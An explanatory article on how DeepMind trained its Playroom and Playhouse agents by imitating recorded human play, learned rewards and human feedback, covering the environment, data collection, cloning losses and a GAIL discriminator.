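# Training DeepMind's Playroom agents by imitation and human feedback

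## The Playroom and the missing reward function

Between 2020 and 2022, a team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained software agents to follow instructions and answer questions inside a simulated house. A person typed requests in ordinary English. The agent steered a virtual robot through the same rooms and had to carry out each request or reply to it. The team called the first version of the house the Playroom and a larger version from 2021 the Playhouse.

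The agents first learned by copying recordings of people playing the same game with one another. The team then improved them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgments of a system's behaviour into a training signal and is now best known for its use in chatbots. By November 2022 the project had collected more than 25 years of real-time interaction involving hundreds of people, according to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022).

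The training has these two stages because nobody could write a program that determines, from the state of the simulated room, whether the agent has done what the person asked.

### The environment

The team built the Playroom in Unity, a commercial engine for video games. Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), give its specification. Every episode starts in a new L-shaped room whose two longest walls measure between 6 and 10 metres, with no part narrower than 4 metres. The software then furnishes it at random:

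- up to 8 wall shelves at varying heights, with doors and windows in varying positions
- 2 to 4 pieces of furniture along the walls
- 2 to 6 small objects on the floor, and another 2 to 6 on top of the furniture

The Playroom draws on 23 kinds of small object, including footballs, mugs, rubber ducks and toy helicopters, and 10 kinds of furniture. Each item comes in one of 10 colours and three sizes, so there are 690 possible small objects (calculated from the published lists). The room is L-shaped, so its corner blocks the view. A player often has to walk around to find out what the room contains, and has to remember what is out of sight.

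Two players share the room, a setter and a solver. The setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and the solver carries it out or answers. Human players look around with the mouse, walk with four keys, grab and drop objects, and type in a chat window. The agents have nearly the same controls. Fifteen times a second, an agent chooses where to look, which of eight directions to move in (if any) and whether to grab, and it can output one word at a time from a vocabulary of about 550.

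The agent receives a low-resolution colour image, 96 by 72 pixels, from the robot's point of view. An outline appears around any object within grasp. The agent also receives the text of the conversation, but no map of the room or list of its contents.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) replaced the single room with a random set of adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. The agent could also rotate, push or pull an object it was holding. The image stayed at 96 by 72 pixels.

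### Policies, rewards and imitation

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. Formally, it is a probability distribution, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. A Playroom agent never has access to the full state, so its policy depends on what it has seen and read so far in the episode. The simpler notation is enough for the arguments below.

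A reward is a number that scores what the agent has just done, and a reward function is whatever produces that number. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by trial and error, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to more reward. Board games and video games suit this method because their rules define winning. Researchers trained agents for StarCraft and Dota, two competitive video games, using wins and losses calculated by programs.

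Imitation learning needs no reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict what a person did at each moment of a recorded episode. The policy therefore learns to reproduce whatever is in the recordings, including clumsiness, misspellings and lapses of attention. Reinforcement learning can train an agent to outperform its human examples, but it needs a reward.

### Why nobody could program the reward

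Almost all work on reinforcement learning algorithms had used simple, programmed rewards, as Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues note in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Most earlier agents that followed language in simulated worlds also learned from such rewards. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) cites Hermann and colleagues (2017) for scripted interactions without humans. Hermann's team gave an agent templated commands, and a program rewarded the agent for carrying them out. This works as long as the researcher writes both the command and the program that checks it, because the meaning of every command is then settled in advance.

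In the Playroom, people made up the requests. DeepMind uses the example "Put the ball close to the box". The closest place to put the ball may be inside the box, but the speaker almost certainly wants it beside the box. A person understands this without noticing the ambiguity, but a programmer writing a reward function has to decide what distance counts as close, whether inside counts, and whether the answer depends on the size of the box.

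The team did write a check of this kind to test finished agents. The simulator issues a command such as "Put a ball near a box", after confirming that no ball starts within 1 metre of any box. The agent scores one if a ball comes within 1 metre of a box at any moment in the next two minutes, and zero otherwise. It therefore scores one for putting the ball inside the box, but also for merely carrying it past the box on the way somewhere else. If it sets the ball down neatly 1.2 metres away, it scores zero, even though the room may be 10 metres long.

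Human players succeeded on this task only 65% of the time. On the other scripted tasks, their success rates ranged from 73% for naming an object's colour to 93% for lifting the right object. Like the agents, the players received no feedback on their scores. Some of the shortfall may be ordinary error, but we can't tell from the scores how much was error and how much was disagreement about what the task was. The team thinks people's sense of a finished task did not always match the programmed definition. That seems right for a word like "near", since other people who judged recordings of the free-form games rated human players successful more than 90% of the time.

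Other requests raise similar problems:

- **Lifting.** The scripted check demands a height of 1 metre. It is not obvious that the same height should apply to a mug and a table.
- **Colour.** "Blue", "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all be correct answers to the same question, and a program accepts only those on its list.
- **Reference.** In one recorded episode a setter who was looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard there and lifted that. The team counts the episode as a success, although a check for the object the setter had presumably meant would have failed it.

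*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives two reasons why programmed rewards are not feasible here: the range of possible interactions is vast and unpredictable, and the criteria for satisfying a request are often ambiguous or subjective. The second problem is harder to solve. Enough programmers could write checks for a great many interactions, but programming can't settle whether a request was satisfied when that depends on what the speaker meant in that situation.

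In 2022 the team trained agents on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks to test whether the skills they learned would carry over to other tasks. The agents did well on the six tasks but scored poorly when people judged how they handled natural requests. The team suggested that the agents "presumably" could not generalise to the variety of human interactions in the test scenarios. Six tasks is a small set, and training on several thousand might give a different result. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can get a high programmed score even when people find it unhelpful.

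### Why human feedback could not come first

If only people can tell whether a request has succeeded, the obvious approach is to have people give the reward. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) accepts this in principle but argues against starting with it. The objection holds even if every human judgment is clear and correct.

An untrained agent moves at random and emits random words. If it satisfies a request once in 1,000 attempts, a person watching it will say "no" about 999 times for every "yes". Because the refusals are all alike, they give the learning algorithm almost no way to distinguish one behaviour from another until the agent succeeds by chance. The expected number of attempts needed for a success is one divided by the success rate, or 1,000 in this example. Playroom episodes last up to two minutes, so a single "yes" could take up to about 33 hours of play. Longer and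 more complex tasks lower the success rate further.

The team also states the point in terms of information. Let $B$ be the agent's behaviour in an episode and $Y$ the yes/no judgment. The information that the judgment carries about the behaviour is

$$I[B;Y] = H[Y] - H[Y \mid B] \le H[Y].$$

Here $H[Y]$ is the entropy of the judgment, a measure in bits of how unpredictable it is before anyone has watched the episode. $H[Y \mid B]$ is the unpredictability that remains once the behaviour is known, for instance because raters disagree. Since this second term cannot be negative, a judgment can never carry more information than its own entropy. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$,

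$$H[Y] = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The paper prints the inequality without numbers. The values below are arithmetic from the formula.

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Upper limit on information per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 1% | 100 | 0.081 bits |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 1 bit |

At a success rate of 0.1%, then, it takes at least 88 judgments to convey as much information as a single judgment can at 50%. A thousand judgments carry at most about 11.4 bits in total, and roughly 10 of those come from the one "yes".

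The table also suggests that an agent doesn't have to be very good before feedback becomes worthwhile. Increasing its success rate from 0.1% to 10% raises the ceiling about fortyfold, while going from 10% to 50% only doubles it. The formula is symmetrical, so yes/no feedback is also of little use for an agent that almost never fails.

Even if every attempt fails, a rater could compare two failures and pick the better one, as in the pairwise preference method of Christiano and colleagues (2017). For example, an agent that walks towards the ball has done better than one that faces the wall. The 2020 team conceded that comparisons can provide a direction of improvement from the start. They still expected a long plateau early in training, with no discernible improvement, and a large increase in the number of episodes that people would have to evaluate. This expectation is based on general properties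 of reinforcement learning, so it is a weaker argument than the yes/no one, which follows from arithmetic if the success rate is low.

### The performance difference lemma

To explain the plateau, the team turned to a standard result that relates the performance of two policies. They cite Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, for it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, credits the result to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). In the 2020 notation it reads

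$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{s} \pi^*(s) \sum_{a} \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy (here, a competent person's) and $\pi$ is the agent's.
- $V^{\pi^*}$ and $V^{\pi}$ are the average values that the expert and the agent achieve, so the left-hand side is the performance gap.
- $\pi^*(s)$ is the share of visits that the expert makes to state $s$.
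- $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities with which each of them takes action $a$ in that state.
- $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving everything afterwards to the agent.

*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026), another theoretical paper, gives a short proof for episodes of fixed length. At any state, the gap between expert and agent has two parts. The first comes from choosing differently now, and is the inner sum in the formula. The second is the gap that remains at the next state if both take the expert's action now. That remaining gap splits in the same way at the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. The total gap is therefore the sum of the first parts over the states along the expert's path.

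Versions of the lemma differ in their constants. If rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step and the state weights sum to one, the right-hand side has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025). The 2020 paper omits this factor, which rescales the gap but doesn't affect the argument.

Suppose, for example, that the robot is standing beside the box holding the ball, and that releasing it now is worth 1 while any other action is worth 0. A person releases the ball 90% of the time and the agent 10% of the time, so the inner sum is 0.8. If this state makes up 5% of the person's visits, it contributes 0.04 to the gap.

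The formula weights each situation by how often the expert encounters it, so the result depends on how the agent would act in situations that a competent person gets into, such as standing beside the box with the right object in hand. An untrained agent hardly ever reaches these situations, because reaching them already takes skill, so it receives no feedback on what to do there and does not learn it. It must reach them often to perform well, but doing so is already most of performing well. The team regards this circularity as the cause of the plateau.

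The lemma also implies that if the agent chooses each action with the same probability as the expert in every state, the gap disappears, because all the differences in the formula are zero. This holds for any reward function, since $Q^{\pi}$ is only ever multiplied by zero. An agent can therefore in principle match people's performance even when nobody can write the reward function down.

The lemma is an identity that holds for any two policies. It does not give the number of attempts learning takes, so the plateau also depends on beginners and experts visiting different states. Matching the expert closes the gap, but an agent may reach the same value, or exceed it, by acting differently. Imitation is also imperfect in practice, and a small mistake can lead the agent into situations the recordings do not cover.

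### Imitation first, judgments second

In 2020 the team concluded that they should build a behavioural prior, a model that produces human-like responses in a variety of interactive contexts, before collecting any human judgments for training. The model has to succeed often enough, and fail intelligibly enough, for a person's judgment to be informative, but it does not have to be good at every request. The 2021 paper adds the practical reason that people are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that shows some rudimentary intelligence.

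Imitation was never supposed to be the whole method. Behavioural cloning gives every moment of an episode equal importance, although success may turn on a single well-timed grab, and it has no means of preferring a person's skill to a person's mistakes. The order of work that DeepMind describes is therefore as follows:

1. Record people playing with people, and train an agent to imitate them.
2. Let people interact with that agent, and collect judgments of its behaviour.
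3. Train a reward model, a network that predicts those judgments.
4. Improve the agent by reinforcement learning, with the model's output as the reward, and return to step 2.

The papers of 2020 and 2021 cover the first step, and the remaining steps followed in 2022.

The missing reward function complicates testing as much as training, and the team relied on three kinds of test. In a scripted probe task, the agent gets a templated command or question, like the "near" task above, and a program checks the result. This takes little effort, but the check is only as accurate as the program's rule. In a live human session, a person plays the setter in real time and people judge whether the agent succeeded. This test is closest to the intended use but takes the most time. In the third, people watch recordings of the agent responding to stored human requests and mark each attempt as a success or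 a failure.

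## Recording people who set each other tasks

To train agents by imitation, the team needed recordings of people talking and moving objects around in a 3D house. There was no archive of these comparable to the internet text that developers of language models can use, so the team had to record its own. It describes its recording procedure as a central contribution of its 2021 work.

The team calls each recorded interaction a language game, a name inspired by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A setter receives a short prompt, turns it into a specific instruction or question, and types it to a solver.

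### How a session ran

The players were contractors recruited through Google's internal labelling platform, according to the appendix of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. They received consent forms under DeepMind's review process for research on human subjects. They earned a fixed hourly rate, so their pay did not depend on whether a task succeeded.

At the start of each session, the team split the participants at random into two equal groups, seated the groups apart, and formed pairs with one member from each. Players did not know who their partner was and could not see their partner's screen or communicate outside the game. This matters for imitation because a spoken hint or a glance at the other screen would have influenced the solver without appearing in the recording. Partners swapped roles every 30 minutes, and the team reshuffled the pairs every hour.

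A single game in 2020 ran as follows:

1. The software generates a new room and draws a prompt at random, in some games with an added constraint called a modifier.
2. The prompt appears on the setter's screen. The solver does not see it.
3. The setter walks around to find out what the room contains.
4. The setter improvises an instruction that fits both the prompt and the room, and types it into the chat window.
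5. The solver carries out the instruction or answers the question.
6. The setter watches and presses a key to end the game, either when satisfied or when certain that the solver cannot succeed. Otherwise the game ends after two minutes.

On average, setters took 26 seconds to pose a task and solvers took 28 seconds to complete it. Solvers therefore spent nearly half of an average game waiting for a task.

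### Prompts and modifiers

The team divided possible interactions into instruction-following, question-answering, play and dialogue, and concentrated on the first two. It reports using 24 base prompts. The appendix gives the wording of 17 of them, each of which tells the setter what to ask for:

- **Movement:** go somewhere, or stand in some position relative to the setter.
- **Handling objects:** lift something, bring one or more objects, or put something on top of, underneath or in some other position relative to something else.
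- **Using one object on another:** touch an object with another object, or push it around with one.
- **Several objects:** put three or more in a row, or move a group into a simple arrangement.
- **Questions:** what colour something is, whether a thing exists in the room, where something is, how many there are, or what the solver is looking at.
- **Free choice:** perform an activity of the setter's choosing.

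The episode counts include another prompt, to do two things in a row, and the description of the tests mentions a "hand me" prompt. These two bring the total to 19 of the 24.

There were 10 modifiers. Three were instructions to refer to objects by colour, to objects by location, or to a location by colour. Six were instructions to use shape words, negations, quantifiers such as "some" and "most", proximity words such as "near" and "next to", words for horizontal position, or words for vertical position. The last was a ban on the words "bed", "door" and "window", which the team used only when the setter had to send the solver somewhere. Presumably setters would otherwise have kept choosing those three destinations.

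For example, a setter with the lifting prompt and the colour modifier saw "Ask the other player to lift something. Try to refer to objects by colour." The team found that modifiers made the setters' language more diverse, and in particular encouraged them to mention attributes other than an object's name. Only six prompts came with modifiers, and each of these had at most seven to draw from. Roughly three games in ten had a modifier (calculated from the episode counts).

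The counts also show how closely the team controlled the mixture. Each of the twelve prompts that never took a modifier has between 13,040 and 14,582 games, while lifting and questions about colour together account for more than a quarter of the corpus. These proportions reflect the team's priorities and are weak evidence of what people would choose to ask a household robot to do.

### Why the team used prompts

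The obvious alternative was to let people play freely and record whatever they did. The team collected a small part of the 2020 data this way, but *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives three reasons for not relying on it:

- **Missing basics.** Adults already know how to recognise objects and act in a simulated world. Their behaviour is complex from the start and takes simpler abilities for granted, so it may be hard for a model to learn from.
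- **Narrow range.** People who follow their own whims may settle into a few favourite activities and leave out others that the agent needs.
- **Bias.** Unsupervised play might fill the data with undesirable biases.

The opposite approach would have been to write fixed scripts for people to act out. The team considers this impossible because researchers would have had to think of every script in advance, including the ambiguous and context-dependent requests people make spontaneously. The same difficulty had ruled out programmed rewards.

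A prompt specifies only the kind of request, and the setter chooses the rest. In the team's example, a setter prompted to ask about the existence of an object could explore the house and then ask whether there is a blue duck in a room without any furniture. Researchers do not have to write such questions in advance. Because the house's layout was random, the same prompt also led to different requests in different episodes.

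The case for prompts seems reasonable, but the team did not report training an agent on an equal amount of free play for comparison, so we don't know how much the prompts helped.

In 2021 the team also let setters give free-form instructions, as long as participants judged them similar to the prompted ones. The team required close monitoring for ethical concerns. One setter told the solver to use any object to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it would roll near the clock. A researcher would be unlikely to script that task, and it would be hard to write a program to check whether the solver had completed it.

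### The two collections

The 2021 episodes lasted five minutes and contained several tasks. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the setters chose when to give a new instruction based on what the solver was doing.

| | 2020, Playroom | 2021, Playhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 549,468 | 275,676 |
| Validation or test episodes | 61,140 | 34,399 |
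| Episode length | up to 2 minutes, mean 55 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Setter instructions per episode | about 1 | 3.98 on average |
| Mean time per instruction | 28 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Unique setter instructions | 320,144 | 778,808 |

The team put the length of the 2020 recordings at approximately two years and that of the 2021 recordings at 2.94 years. These two figures do not seem to measure the same thing. In 2020, 610,608 episodes with a mean length of 55 seconds come to about 1.06 years. In 2021, 310,075 episodes of five minutes come to about 2.95 years. (Both totals are arithmetic from the published counts.)

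The 2021 figure therefore matches the running time of the recordings, while the 2020 figure is about double. The most likely explanation is that in 2020 the team counted the setter's and solver's time separately, which would give 2.13 years. This would fit with how the team trained its agents, using both players' recordings in 2020 but only the solver's in 2021. However, allowing every 2020 episode its full two minutes would give 2.3 years, which also rounds to two, so the totals are not enough to confirm this explanation. By running time, the 2021 collection is almost 2.8 times as long as the 2020 one, not one and a half times as the headline figures suggest.

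The 320,144 different setter utterances from 2020 are good evidence that people varied their wording, but only a rough guide to how many different things they asked for. The team equates them with the same number of unique tasks, although "lift the red ball" and "please lift the red ball" are two utterances that set one task. The same words can also set a different task in another room, where the ball is behind a wardrobe.

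The vocabulary of about 550 words also does not cover everything people typed in 2020. The team took the 500 most frequent words from a sample of the recordings and added words needed for its scripted tests. A program then corrected common misspellings, such as "araange" and "aeroplain", and replaced unrecognised words with words from the list that were similar enough. It replaced any remaining words with a placeholder for "unknown". The correction table also turned plurals into singulars, so "aeroplanes" became "airplane". An agent trained on this text could still learn from words like "three" or "all" that a request involved several objects, but not from the plural itself.

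### The object next to the magenta table

The team illustrates two episodes in full, including the one mentioned earlier in which the solver lifted a blue keyboard although the setter had probably meant a red aeroplane. That episode shows what a recording includes and leaves out.

The setter's prompt was to have the solver lift something, and the setter typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The phrase "the object" suggests there is only one candidate, but the aeroplane and the keyboard were both near the table.

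The setter could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "the red aeroplane". The team does not mention whether this game had a modifier, but two of the modifiers available for lifting would encourage the wording the setter used. One is an instruction to refer to objects by location, and the other is a suggestion to use words like "next to". If either was in use, the method partly caused the ambiguity. That is not necessarily a fault, since people also describe things by location outside experiments, and an agent has to handle those descriptions.

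The solver's action matched the words of the request, so most people who saw only the solver's camera view and the chat would probably agree with the team that it succeeded. The belief that the setter meant the aeroplane is itself an inference from where the setter was looking, since nobody recorded what the setter had in mind.

For behavioural cloning, the episode becomes a series of examples in which the solver reads this sentence, sees these images, and turns, walks and grabs the keyboard. These are good examples, because lifting an object next to the table is a sensible response to a request for the object next to the table. But if the solver had misread the message and lifted a mug from the bed, the episode would have entered the training data in the same form, and cloning would have trained the agent to copy the mistake.

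### What an agent can learn from the recordings

The main strength of the recordings is that they show how people handle words that nobody has defined. About 24,400 of the 2020 games had the modifier asking for proximity words (calculated from the episode counts). When the task was to put one object near another, the solver had to choose a distance, which could depend on the room, the furniture and the size of the objects. An agent can imitate those choices without anyone having to specify a distance for "near".

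The recordings are less informative in several other respects.

Players in the 2020 data took few actions, and when they moved, they mostly went forward. Speech was even rarer. A setter typically spoke once per episode, so only about one time step in 2,000 contained any language to imitate. Plain behavioural cloning produced very poor language, however long the training lasted. The team suspected that the frequent examples of moving and looking outweighed the rare examples of speech. Before training, it shortened every run of idle steps to two. It also added training objectives that gave the agent something to learn at every step.

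The 2021 recordings also contain a lot of idling, which took up 69% of an episode on average and at least 91% in a quarter of episodes. Some of this must be waiting, since four instructions at 39 seconds each fill only about 155 of the 300 seconds, and the solver presumably had no task for much of the remaining time. An agent needs to learn to wait for instructions, but not from hundreds of thousands of examples.

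The recordings don't distinguish mistakes from good play. Human raters judged 93.27% of the human instruction-following episodes successful. At that rate, around 41,000 episodes in the whole 2020 collection would show a failed attempt. The team could correct typos such as "araange" with a table of misspellings, but it had no similar way to correct a clumsy grab or a forgotten instruction.

The recordings do not mark whether the solver succeeded. The setter pressed the same key to end the game after a success or when the case was hopeless, so the team had to ask other people to watch the episodes and judge them. Individual raters agreed with the majority verdict on roughly nine out of ten human episodes. Because the recordings did not mark success, the 2022 reward model also required a separate round of human marks.

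Setters usually pressed the key to end the game soon after the solver succeeded. When the solver gave a spoken answer, more than 95% of games ended within five seconds of it. The 2020 agent therefore had few examples of what to do after completing a task, or of how to respond if the setter objected. The longer episodes of 2021 helped because they included the move from one task to the next.

**The agents' range of skills depends on what people asked for.** The agents improved with more recordings in both years, but recording more of the same games does not add a skill that none of them contains. The original 2021 data does not include the verb "to clear" in the sense of removing everything from a table or shelf. The agent trained on that data could not carry out the command, even though the data included many examples of people picking up objects and putting them elsewhere. The team then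 recorded people clearing surfaces and continued training with those episodes added. About one hour of demonstrations was enough for near-optimal performance.

That is little extra work for one verb, and it suggests the agent already had most of the necessary skills. But somebody first had to notice that the verb was missing and write a new prompt for it. With prompts, the researchers didn't have to write out every request, but they still had to anticipate the kinds of request an agent would meet.

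## The 2020 agent, trained by imitation and a learned discriminator

The team used the 2020 recordings to train the agent by behavioural cloning and to train a discriminator, a separate network that estimates whether a stretch of behaviour came from a person or the agent. The agent also practised in simulated rooms, where the discriminator provided its reward. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes the method and compares the full agent with versions that lacked some of its parts.

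A single network learned to play both setter and solver. It receives no role label, but only the setter's input contains a prompt, which distinguishes the two roles.

### One time step through the network

Suppose the agent is the solver and has just received the message "lift the yellow duck". Fifteen times a second, it processes the current image and text as follows:

1. **Image.** A residual network (ResNet), a common type of image-processing network, reduces the 96-by-72-pixel image to a grid of 6 by 5 cells. It describes each cell with a vector, a list of 512 numbers.
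2. **Text.** The agent looks up a vector of the same length for each word. It has 16 places for the prompt, 16 for the other player's message and one for the word it output itself at the previous step.
3. **Combination.** These 63 vectors, and two extra ones that collect results, enter a transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models. In each of its eight layers, every vector can take in information from all the others, so the vector for "duck" can draw on the part of the image that shows the duck.
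4. **Memory.** A long short-term memory network (LSTM) combines a summary of the transformer's output with a state it carries over from earlier steps. The current image shows only what is in front of the robot, so the agent depends on this state to keep track of the rest of the room.
5. **Action.** Several small networks, or heads, convert the result into probabilities for looking, moving, grabbing and speaking. The agent draws its action at random from these probabilities.

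People do nothing at most moments of an episode, so the team gave the agent extra heads that determine whether it acts. If they select inaction, the simulator does not receive the movement or word that the other heads selected.

The agent chooses the components of an action one after another, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(k)} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_t^{(<k)}\big).$$

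Here $o_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has observed up to time $t$, $a_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th component of the action, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Suppose half the players go round a table by looking and walking left, and the other half by looking and walking right. An agent that chose the looking and walking components independently would look one way and walk in the opposite direction half the time.

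The look action uses the same idea on a smaller scale. A mouse can move by any amount, so there is no short list of options. The agent treats its view as a square, divides it into nine smaller squares and picks one. It then divides that square in the same way and continues until it has made five choices. This distinguishes $9^5 = 59{,}049$ positions with only nine options per choice. The agent can also assign high probability to both the far left and the far right without favouring the middle, which is useful because people's recorded look actions cluster around the centre, for small adjustments, and along the borders, for large turns.

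People typed whole messages and sent them by pressing Enter, but the agent outputs words one at a time. The team therefore spread each recorded message over successive steps in the training data, so that the agent had to predict "lift" at one step and "the" at the next. Agents performed better this way, although the team did not establish why.

### The cloning loss

Behavioural cloning adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded human actions more probable. For a batch of $B$ recorded sequences, the loss, which training tries to minimise, is

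$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta\big(a_{n,t} \mid o_{n,\le t}\big),$$

where $a_{n,t}$ is what the person did at time $t$ of sequence $n$. If a person grabbed the duck and the agent had given that action a probability of 10%, this moment adds 2.30 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 100% nothing.

The formula comes from comparing whole episodes. The team wanted the agent's distribution over episodes to be as close as possible to people's, and measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of each of the player's actions and each of the room's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The room's responses do not depend on the agent's weights, so only the action terms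 affect training.

The agent therefore needs no model of how the room behaves, and it never acts during cloning. The team multiplied the loss for words by 50 because words are rare in the recordings.

### How small errors compound

An agent's actions determine what it encounters next, but cloning doesn't account for this. If the agent turns slightly too far on its way to the duck, the next image differs a little from those in the recordings. Its next action is then less reliable and can lead to a still less familiar view. People rarely made this mistake, so they rarely demonstrated how to recover from it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, say that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data because these errors compound.

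*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* states the problem as a bound, which it takes from Ross and colleagues (2011). Let $\varepsilon$ be the agent's error rate per step in predicting human actions, and $T$ the number of steps. If each error cost only the step on which it occurred, the expected loss would be $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, an error also spoils every step after it. An error at step $t$ then costs about $T-t$ steps, so the expected loss is at most about

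$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

This is what the notation $O(\varepsilon T^2)$ expresses, leaving out the constant factor.

Solvers in the recordings took 28 seconds on average to complete a task, or 420 steps at the agent's rate. At an illustrative rate of one error per 1,000 steps, the agent would lose an average of 0.42 steps per task if errors stayed isolated, but up to about 88 if each error spoiled every later step. Doubling the task's length would double the first figure and quadruple the second.

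The performance difference lemma suggested that an agent matches people's results if it matches their actions in every situation. The bound gives the worst case when the match is only approximate. In practice, an agent that walks past the duck can turn round and try again if it has learned to respond sensibly to what it now sees. The team worked on this by adding training objectives that improved the agent's responses to unfamiliar input and by having the agent practise in the simulator.

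### Two auxiliary losses

The team used two extra objectives, or auxiliary losses. Both make the network connect words with what is visible.

The first is language matching. A small classifier attached to the transformer receives an image and an instruction, and estimates the probability $C_\theta$ that they come from the same episode. For half of its examples they do. For the other half, the team shifted the instructions by one place within the batch, so that the images from episode 1 came with the instruction from episode 2, and so on, with the last episode taking the instruction from the first:

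$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\ln C_\theta\big(o^{V}_{n,t},\,o^{L}_{n,t}\big) + \ln\big(1 - C_\theta(o^{V}_{n,t},\,o^{L}_{\mathrm{shift}(n),t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $o^V$ is the image and $o^L$ is the instruction. The first term is small when the classifier accepts true pairs, and the second is small when it rejects the shifted ones. To do well, the network has to represent features of the image that the instruction mentions. For example, a person told to lift a red robot will usually end up with something red in the middle of the view.

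Language matching needs no labels beyond the recordings. Some errors are unavoidable, since two setters in the same batch may have asked for the same thing, and a solver who has just started searching may be facing a blank wall. The loss is still useful as long as the classifier does better than chance.

This loss works for solvers because they walk up to the objects they handle. Setters often mention things on the other side of a crowded room, and the team found that language matching did not teach the agent to recognise objects at that distance. The team therefore added a second objective, the object-in-view loss. At each step, the software proposes a colour and an object, such as "yellow duck", and the network predicts whether an object matching that description is in view. The correct answer is yes half of the time.

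The answers come from the simulator's list of the objects in each image. This list is privileged information, meaning that the agent can use it in training but not when it acts. Nobody had to label the images by hand, but the method would not carry over directly to a robot in a real house, where no such list exists. The team thinks ordinary image labelling by people could probably give equivalent results.

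Adding the two losses greatly improved the agent's speech as a setter. A program checked how often the coloured objects that the agent mentioned were in the room. The cloning-only agent scored 0.241, and the agent with both losses scored 0.660. People scored 0.870, falling short of 1 partly because they used colour words that the program did not recognise. An agent that received no images scored 0.077.

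The cloning-only agent already produced sentences about as long as the improved agent's, with equally varied words. The auxiliary losses therefore seem to have improved the link between the agent's words and the room more than its fluency. The measure of this link is rough, since "Is there a train in the room?" is a good question even when there is no train. The team added both losses at once, so the scores also do not show how much each contributed.

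### Turning resemblance into a reward

The auxiliary losses help the agent interpret what it sees, but they give it no practice dealing with the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning can provide that practice if there is a reward. To get a reward from the recordings, the team used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced.

GAIL trains two networks against each other. The discriminator receives situations from human recordings and from the agent's own play, and outputs the probability $D$ that a given situation comes from a person. Its loss is

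$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{DISC}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*(s)}\big[\ln D_\phi(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(s)}\big[\ln(1 - D_\phi(s))\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the discriminator's weights, the first average runs over situations $s$ in human play, and the second over situations in the agent's play. The agent then receives the reward

$$r(s) = -\ln\big(1 - D_\phi(s)\big).$$

A situation that the discriminator rates 10% likely to be human earns 0.11, one at 50% earns 0.69, and one at 90% earns 2.30. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences, so the reward changes too.

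For a perfectly trained discriminator,

$$D(s) = \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s) + \pi_\theta(s)},$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ and $\pi_\theta(s)$ are the shares of time that people and the agent spend in situation $s$. Suppose people stand in front of the requested object three times as often as the agent does. Then $D$ is 0.75 there and the reward is 1.39, so the agent has an incentive to go there more often. Once the agent spends the same share of its time in every situation as people do, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. Every situation then earns 0.69, and the agent has nothing more to gain by changing its behaviour.

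The original GAIL compares pairs of situations and actions. The DeepMind team compared only situations and left the choice of action to cloning. Cloning trains the agent to act like a person in situations people have been in, and the discriminator reward trains it to return to those situations after a mistake.

### What the discriminator receives

The formulas assume that $s$ is the full state of the room, which neither network can observe, so the team substituted a short sequence of observations. At each moment, the discriminator receives images and text sampled at intervals from about the last second of play. It processes them with its own ResNet and transformer, and a second transformer combines the results across time. Unlike a single image, a sequence contains evidence about movement, such as whether the robot is approaching an object or backing away from it.

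The huge amount of detail in these short films created a new problem, because a classifier can use any of it. The discriminator might memorise that a certain patch of pixels had an exact shade of pink in one human recording, and then reject everything without that patch. It would classify its training examples correctly, but its reward would have nothing to do with the task. The team knew of no earlier work that had applied GAIL to such complex input.

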